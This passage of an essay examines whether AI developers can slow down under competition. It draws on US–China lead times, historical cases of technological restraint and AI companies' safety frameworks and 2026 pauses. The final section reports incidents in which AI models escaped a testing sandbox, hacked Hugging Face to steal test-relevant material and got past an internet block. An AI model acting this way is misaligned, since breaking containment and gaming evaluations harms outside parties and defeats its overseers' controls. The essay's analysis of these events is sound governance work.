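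The delay from abstaining could be longer than these gaps, because followers learn from leaders. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers would also slow down when American models stopped improving, at least until they found other ways to make progress. Tom's Hardware suggests that better defences against distillation and tighter controls on chips could widen the gap to nine months.

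### What a delay could buy

A company that waits can postpone when a given level of capability is first reached, but only until the next developer reaches it. If rivals keep their pace, the postponement lasts as long as the company's wait or its lead, whichever is shorter. The table applies this to a six-week wait, the length of one Anthropic announced in November 2026, and to a six-month wait.

| Who waits | Result of six weeks' delay | Result of six months' delay |
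|---|---|---|
| One company, level with a rival | No postponement; it falls 6 weeks behind | No postponement; it falls 6 months behind |
| One company with a 3-month lead | 6 weeks' postponement; half its lead remains | 3 months' postponement; it falls 3 months behind |
| All US companies, with a 7-month lead over China | 6 weeks' postponement; 5½ months' lead remains | 6 months' postponement; 1 month's lead remains |

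WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American companies are usually at most "a few months" apart, which I take to mean three. If a company with that lead delays for six months instead of three, it falls back another three months but doesn't postpone the technology any further, because a competitor would have built it after three.

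The calculation leaves out how rivals react. They may ease off a little when a competitor slows down, as they do in Gan's model, which would lengthen the postponement. They may also hire the competitor's engineers and win its customers, which would shorten it. The waiting company can also make its own model safer even if waiting doesn't delay the frontier. Six weeks of security work, for example, might prevent the model from being stolen.

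Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" spent making AI systems behave as intended, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. At the measured gaps, a single company could gain only about six weeks by waiting. All the American companies together could gain only about seven months before Chinese developers caught up, unless those developers slowed down as well.

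### Beliefs about rivals

Companies and governments act on what they think their rivals will do, and they can be wrong. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people said the United States needed a bigger lead over China before it could slow down. Qian asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels big enough, a bigger one won't bring the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

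Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans overrate several Chinese advantages. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for Chinese developers' shortage of advanced chips.

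These arguments are reasons to doubt that China has a hidden advantage that would let it surge ahead during a short slowdown. A long slowdown may still be unsafe, because a follower seven months behind can catch up without such an advantage.

### The bomb and the missile gap

The American atomic bomb project began with the fear that Germany might build a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But by mid-1942 the German authorities had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb.

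The Americans learned this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, he recalled telling an army officer that the United States now wouldn't need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

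Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, drew the opposite conclusion. He had joined because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. His departure had no visible effect on the date of the first bomb test, which the laboratory carried out on 16 July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender.

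In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers, and he thought that most of his colleagues felt no moral scruples at all. Competition with Germany had started the project, but the work continued after Germany had dropped out. This weakens the hope that correcting a mistaken belief will stop a race, and it also counts against the idea that competition explains everything.

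The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, but this does not prove that someone else would have built one anyway, because the American project helped the Soviet one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the design, and two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee to speed up the work. Without the American bomb, the Soviet one would probably have come later.

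In the "missile gap" of about 1960, the Soviet Union was a real rival but much weaker than Americans believed. The Gaither Report, which a panel of advisers gave President Dwight Eisenhower in November 1957, warned that Soviet long-range missiles might threaten American bombers by 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. On 21 September 1961, drawing on satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number was probably about four.

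Kennedy's government expanded the American missile force anyway, and it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In a speech in San Francisco that September, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, said the United States would not have built so large an arsenal had it known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one, so the mistaken belief had helped to create real competition.

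We can't tell from these two cases how often fears about rivals are wrong. Soviet engineers did launch the first satellite in 1957, and some states do arm in secret. But the cases show that a false belief can start or enlarge a programme, and that the programme may continue after people stop believing it. AI may be harder to judge than missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it can't be counted. But anyone can test a released model, so uncertainty is greatest about what laboratories have not yet released.

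### Is China racing for superintelligence?

What Chinese developers would do if the Americans slowed down matters more for replaceability than how good Chinese models are today. A country racing for superintelligence would use the opening to overtake, while one that mostly adapts foreign advances for its own economy might slow down too.

There is some evidence of a race. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which is a much more modest aim. Some companies have been clearer. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called artificial general intelligence only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes another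 possible path to general intelligence, in which the city of Wuhan embeds AI throughout its industry and public life and the systems learn from the data. It suggests that American observers may miss this path because they concentrate on language models.

However, China's main policy document of 2025, the "AI Plus" plan issued by its cabinet in August, is about using AI throughout the economy and sets no target for human-level AI. It aims for new intelligent devices and AI agents to be used in more than 70 per cent of their potential applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications and that it brought unprecedented risks. Chinese officials were still warning of threats to security and governance in September 2026, according to The Korea Times.

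Rendall and colleagues add that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded in 2026 that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They write that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which benefits from a policy of competition. They doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

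Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not yet racing for superintelligence, though some Chinese companies say they want to build it. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, and they give little indication of what Beijing would do if its companies came close to building it. A plan to spread AI through the economy can also pay for the data centres and engineers a later race would need.

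### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. If people believe they must win, they have less patience for safety work and public debate about how to use the technology. Rivals who hear such talk may feel threatened and respond in kind, which makes a real race more likely.

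The assurance game shows how this could happen, because each side holds back only if it expects the other to. A government that hears a rival's officials promise to win will expect less restraint from them. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

Rendall and colleagues' own reading of China also suggests a limit to the argument. They find that China does not appear to have joined a race for superintelligence, although American politicians and executives have talked about a race for years. Such talk may take a long time to start a race, or may do so only alongside something more tangible, such as a large government programme. Neither they nor Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh have separated the effect of rhetoric from the effects of chip controls and real advances in capability, which happened over the same period.

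A common reply to the argument is that caution about China rests on what Chinese developers can do, whatever anyone calls it. If the United States stopped for a year, a country seven months behind could take the lead, even if it doesn't plan to today. A promise from Beijing wouldn't remove that possibility, so Amodei, as WKAR quotes him, wants any agreement either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that cheating would not be fatal.

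Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, arguing that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of that lead, spending the time on safety when AI became dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war rather than let a rival gain such an advantage, and that an American government might not spend the lead on safety. Qian's experience in Washington supports the second objection.

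The reply is right that capability matters, but a rival that can build something may not be determined to build it. In 1960 the Soviet Union was able to build hundreds of missiles but had built only a few. A rival's capability is a reason to insist on inspection before relying on its restraint, but developers rely on that restraint only if they slow down by more than their lead. If all the American developers waited six weeks, they would still be ahead of China even with a four-month lead, the smallest that Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and 2025.

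## Technologies that norms held back, and technologies they did not

The fourth premise is that no norm is strong enough to change what competition rewards. History offers a test, because people objected to many technologies before AI, and some would have made their owners rich or powerful. If the premise is true, somebody should have built those anyway.

### Why useful technologies might be inevitable

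Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a path of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics use the term more than supporters do, often to dismiss a claim, but some scholars have defended careful versions of the view.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture would be false if such a technology were physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or if people could develop it but never did, even while they continued other research. A norm that held forever could bring about the second case.

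The conjecture assumes that neglected technologies get easier to develop. Better instruments and general understanding bring down the cost until a tiny effort is enough. Suppose a project costs $1 billion today, and progress elsewhere halves the cost every five years. After 50 years it would cost about $1 million, and the norm would have to restrain every university department and rich enthusiast instead of just a few governments and large companies.

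Bostrom's claim is only about whether technologies eventually arrive. He adds that people may gain a capability without using it, and that the effects may depend on which technologies come first and on the laws and customs around them.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt powerful technologies grow richer or win wars, and others must copy them or fall behind. Technologies that bring power therefore spread even if most people dislike them, and, as in natural selection, nobody has to plan it.

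Dafoe thought that how far determinism holds depends on the scale of analysis. Competition may leave societies little choice over centuries but still leave a single government plenty of choice over a decade, and most decisions about AI are made on that shorter timescale.

### The record of restraint

The main objection to determinism is that people leave many valuable technologies alone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) thinks concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed some of them, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

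Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This suggests that people can fail to pursue a large reward for a decade even when nobody is holding back on purpose. It isn't evidence against the fourth premise, because no norm discouraged the development of penicillin.

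*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looks more closely at geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering, here meaning putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

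Institutions gave these norms much of their force. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but rarely for blocking something useful. A company that had infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics would have risked being fined and losing its standing with doctors.

Nuclear power also complicates Bostrom's argument that neglected technologies get easier to develop. Reactors became cheaper at first as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then gave buyers another reason to avoid nuclear power. A norm against a technology can therefore slow the progress that would otherwise weaken the norm, at least when engineers learn mainly by building.

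The greatest weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's unclear who could have collected the benefits. A power company that replaces coal with nuclear energy doesn't get paid for the lung disease it prevents. AI Impacts can't say whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This matters for the fourth premise because a company that holds back loses only the benefits it could have collected.

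Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of technology, has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many still need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. English inventors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

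Many of these cases don't test the force of norms. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it would have had few military uses. Maas suggests that electric cars may have lost to petrol cars around 1900 because buyers found petrol more masculine, but poor batteries explain the loss equally well. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years, which supports Dafoe's theory as much as Maas's. The shoguns faced no serious foreign threat for most of that time, and Japan armed itself with modern guns soon after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854.

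But there is also a bias in the other direction, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and it's easy to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas warns that determinists can make their theory impossible to refute by saying that any society that took an unusual path was not a proper technological civilisation. He would rather accept such cases as evidence and then argue about how much weight each deserves.

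### What would count as a fair test

A case tests the fourth premise only if people could have built the technology, it offered them a large advantage, and there was a norm against it. If the technology was infeasible or offered little advantage, people didn't need a norm to hold back.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a similar standard, but also requires the feared harm to fall on someone other than the decision-maker, which excludes cases of self-preservation. This requirement helps show how far ethics can override self-interest, but it is too strict for AI, since a catastrophe could harm the developers too.

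The four cases below all come from biology, where scientists have argued about restraint the longest. None meets every condition perfectly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible examples that it has not investigated.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might make people ill. Berg agreed to postpone the experiment because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe.

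One laboratory's restraint did not hold back the field for long. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes this as an experiment Mertz could not perform because of the hazard. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method, and Mertz's contribution went largely unrecognised. This fits the third premise well, since others went ahead within two years and the person who had held back lost out.

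A collective pause worked better. On 26 July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that Berg's group thought most dangerous. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalled fears of new plagues and irreversible environmental damage. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

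In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing. Some others had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

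Recombinant DNA was feasible, and its commercial value was becoming clear. Stanford filed for a patent in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the pause stopped only certain experiments, for about seven months. Scientists also had a reason besides conscience to comply, because the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. Congress considered several bills to regulate the work and passed none.

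The rules came under strain once scientists were racing towards a product. In the competition to clone the insulin gene, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines by using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH certified it. A Harvard team followed the guidelines and took its experiment with human genes to a high-containment laboratory in England. In 1978 Genentech won the race to make human insulin in bacteria, using genes it had built chemically, which the guidelines restricted less. Yi finds little evidence in these races that anyone effectively regulated the technology, although Stanford had claimed that its patent would help enforce safety.

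The norm therefore delayed the work slightly and made scientists much more careful. It never had to support a permanent ban, because most scientists soon concluded from experience that the danger was small. It would have been a much harder test of the norm if the pause had shown that the danger was large.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at chosen points. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The court also confirmed the birth of a third edited child.

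The norm failed to stop He, but it seems to have deterred others. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he also wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. Many countries also prohibit the practice by law. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 in 2020, and China made it a specific criminal offence soon afterwards. Since 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications for such trials.

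Grace finds it striking that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, although it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. But they give up little by abstaining now. Doctors already had ways to keep the twins' father from passing on HIV, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Making children much healthier or more intelligent would probably take a great many edits, which nobody knows how to make safely. A government that tried would wait 20 years or more for the benefit.

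Companies began to test the norm more openly in 2025. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research into editing embryos to prevent disease, and Preventive said it had raised $30 million. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not try to create a baby until research had shown the method was safe. Three scientific and industry bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium in May. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of the year.

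If editing becomes safe, the advantage will grow and the norm will come under pressure that has so far been absent. A wealthy couple could then travel to a country that permits it, so each national ban would stop fewer of the people who want it.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans their development, production and stockpiling, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has no inspection system.

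The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme in secret. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that hid much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

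AI Impacts cites the Soviet programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what others consider unethical. A treaty backed the norm, but the Soviet Union still broke it for about two decades. Of the four cases, this one supports the fourth premise most strongly.

But the United States had stopped developing germ weapons, and the Soviet Union did not overtake it. The United States still had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet advantage in germ warfare changed little in the balance between them. The norm also had some effect on the Soviet government, which hid its programme and never openly threatened anyone with it.

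The Soviet programme, like the missile gap, involved a belief about a rival that later evidence did not support. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme. He visited American sites with a Soviet inspection team in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Inspections 15 years earlier might have removed that justification but might not have ended the programme, since institutions of that size have other reasons to continue.

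### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe, and asked funders to say they would not pay for such work.

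Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, abandoned that research. Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester during 2025, and a charity called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supports work on the risks. By the end of 2025, no laboratory had announced that it would go ahead with making mirror cells.

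Scientists disagree more about which research to allow. Mirror-image molecules might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and making them is harmless in itself. But a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would help chemists produce the molecules in quantity and be an important step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in Hangzhou, has argued that fear of mirror life should not stop research on the molecules.

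Following this norm has so far required almost no sacrifice, because mirror bacteria aren't feasible yet, most of their benefits are available from mirror molecules, and anyone who released one could be among its victims. The case shows that scientists can agree on a limit before a technology has investors, employees and customers, but it's too early to tell whether the limit will last when the work becomes cheap.

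### How AI compares

The table compares the four cases with the most capable AI.

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of advantage | Large, and soon commercial | Small now, perhaps large later | Disputed, and smaller for nuclear powers | Small | Very large, with profitable uses along the way |
| Capable actors | A small community of laboratories | Many clinics and laboratories | Dozens of states | None yet | A few American companies, with Chinese ones months behind |
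| Visibility of cheating | High, because scientists publish | Low until someone announces a birth | Low | Probably low | High for released models, low for unreleased ones |
| Law behind the norm | No federal law, but conditions on funding | Bans in at least 75 countries | A treaty without inspections | No specific ban by the end of 2025 | Some duties, but no general ban on building |
| Result | A short pause, then more care | Three known births, then no confirmed others | The US stopped, the USSR cheated | Scientists have held back so far | Development continues, with short pauses by some companies |

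AI looks hardest to restrain on the first row because it earns money at every stage. Maas notes in his Verfassungsblog essay that countries have found it easier to drop technologies that take a long time to develop, may not pay off and earn nothing in the meantime. AI Impacts also expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than nuclear plant builders or geoengineers could.

The number of capable actors is less discouraging. The top American developers are few enough to meet in one room, as the recombinant DNA scientists did at Asilomar, but they don't depend on a common funder like the NIH. To outlast the American lead, an agreement would also have to include Chinese developers. As open-weight models spread, many more people can modify a powerful AI that they could not have trained.

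Cheating would be easier to detect in some parts of AI development than in others. Large data centres are hard to hide, but, as AI Impacts points out, it may be difficult to tell one that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine. A half-built nuclear reactor, by contrast, is unmistakable. A company could also use a model internally for months before outsiders learn of it.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on those who offer the most powerful models in Europe, but it doesn't forbid building them. A norm against building superintelligence therefore has less legal support than the norm against creating gene-edited babies, although it is under much greater pressure.

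Norms to restrain AI would also come later in the field's growth. The taboo on geoengineering research formed while few people worked on it, whereas thousands have already built careers on AI. Even the geoengineering taboo proved fragile. After a climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

The comparison is less discouraging for a narrow norm than for a broad one. In all four cases, scientists could still work in most of their field. They gave up germ weapons but continued to study germs, and doctors can use CRISPR to treat a patient as long as they don't alter the patient's descendants. The closest equivalent in AI would be a norm against a particular practice, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Companies could still sell most of what they sell today,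 but they would give up more than the mirror-life scientists have, because that practice might put one of them ahead.

### Whether norms stopped only what few people wanted

A defender of the fourth premise can argue that restraint succeeded mostly where people gave up little. Mirror bacteria are nearly useless, heritable editing offers few parents anything that embryo testing doesn't, and the recombinant DNA pause lasted only months. The United States lost little by renouncing germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. On this view, self-interest would have led to the same decisions without the norms.

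The larger sacrifices that AI Impacts studied only partly answer this. Societies gave up huge benefits from nuclear power and faster vaccine trials, but those benefits would have been spread over millions of people. The cases show that norms can hold back a technology despite a large public benefit. They are weaker evidence that norms can do so when companies expect a large private profit, as AI companies do.

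People have to judge how valuable a technology is, and norms affect their judgement. In the early 1970s both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons, so germ weapons should have been about equally useful to them. Calculations of military advantage don't easily explain why the Americans decided they could do without germ weapons while the Soviet government spent a fortune on them.

Persuasion had played a part in the American decision. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger that cheap germ weapons would mainly help weaker countries. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's argument was strategic, but it started from the belief that using germs was out of the question.

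Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s, and many of its officers wanted a bomb. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats campaigned against one, and the divided party postponed the decision. During the delay the officers began to doubt that a bomb was worth what it would cost the rest of the armed forces, and Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Many officers had wanted a bomb before the delay, so their later doubts do not show that Sweden never had much to gain from one. Moral objections were only part of the cause, because Sweden also expected some American protection.

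Believing that a technology is inevitable can also influence these judgements. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that such a belief has real consequences when influential people hold it, even if it is false. For example, a minister who thinks superintelligence is inevitable will see less point in giving it up.

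This reply is stronger for superintelligence than for today's models. Customers already pay for today's models, so no campaign will persuade companies that these models have no commercial value. Nobody has yet earned anything from superintelligence, and its value is a forecast that depends on whether anyone can control it. Norms and evidence about risk therefore have more room to change what governments and companies think they would gain from it.

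Even a norm with that much influence may not be strong enough for AI. As AI Impacts points out, the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the number of people who used them, so a norm that most people followed prevented most of the harm. He Jiankui's breach directly affected three children. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one developer who ignored the norm could do as much damage as if nobody had followed it.

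## What AI companies' safety promises have done under competition

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023, and in 2026 two of the largest also paused training and held back finished models. No law forced them to pause. Voluntary commitments, like ethical norms, depend on conscience and reputation, so whether these promises hold is a test of the fourth premise on AI itself.

Four questions help to judge a promise:

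1. Did keeping it cost the company anything?
2. Did it bind the company when rivals did not follow?
3. Could outsiders check it?
4. Did it last?

Suppose a restaurant promises to stop serving tuna to protect the species. It gives up little if it hardly ever sold tuna, but makes a real sacrifice if tuna was its most popular dish and the restaurant next door still serves it. Diners can read the menu but can't look in the freezer, and they won't know for a year or two whether the restaurant will quietly start serving tuna again.

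### Promises with a way out

The main written promises are safety frameworks. In each, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards before it trains or releases a model that has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later.

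Anthropic's policy faced a small test in February 2025, which Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed to test the model. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

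Amodei called the decision painful, but the company lost only a week, and the tests came out in its favour. Holding the model back for months while rivals sold similar ones would have been much harder.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm.

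This turns the third premise into company policy, and the reasoning is fairly good for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will pick the system that refuses least, so strict safeguards on other, equally capable systems protect fewer people. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If a rival is running an AI that it can't control, OpenAI would make the world more dangerous by running a second one.

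The clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 30 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 50 per cent and still be more protective than its rival, provided it judged that the change added little risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change, which is probably the clause's best protection because customers and journalists could then object.

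Other companies made similar exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework in February 2025 that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only some developers adopt them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now delay development for safety only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps of safety goals and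 regular risk reports. Theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake* describes this as a shift away from "a unilateral hard stop" and argues that a safety check has little force if nobody outside the company can halt the work.

The pledge therefore lasted less than two and a half years, and by Anthropic's own account it ended because rivals had not made the same promise. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a company that is level with its rivals can't postpone a technology by waiting alone. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge without any guarantee that others would join. The main change by 2026 was probably that keeping it would have required a much larger sacrifice.

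### What the companies held back in 2026

In the same year, both companies gave up time or sales that no published promise clearly required them to give up. These are the main cases:

| When | What the company held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | No incident, but the company judged it too dangerous | About 4 months |
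| Summer | Anthropic: some riskier training and outside hacking tests | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI: one type of training for models it planned to deploy | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company | 2 weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got past a block on internet access | Until it had more safeguards |
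| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | No announced end |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least 6 weeks |
| November | Anthropic: use of new frontier models to improve later ones | No incident | 14 days per model |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training a large model, so delaying it delays everything that follows. A company that only holds back a release can still use the finished model internally and keep building the next one.

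### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI's August pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. The models reportedly found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

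On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models meant for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until restarting it on 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

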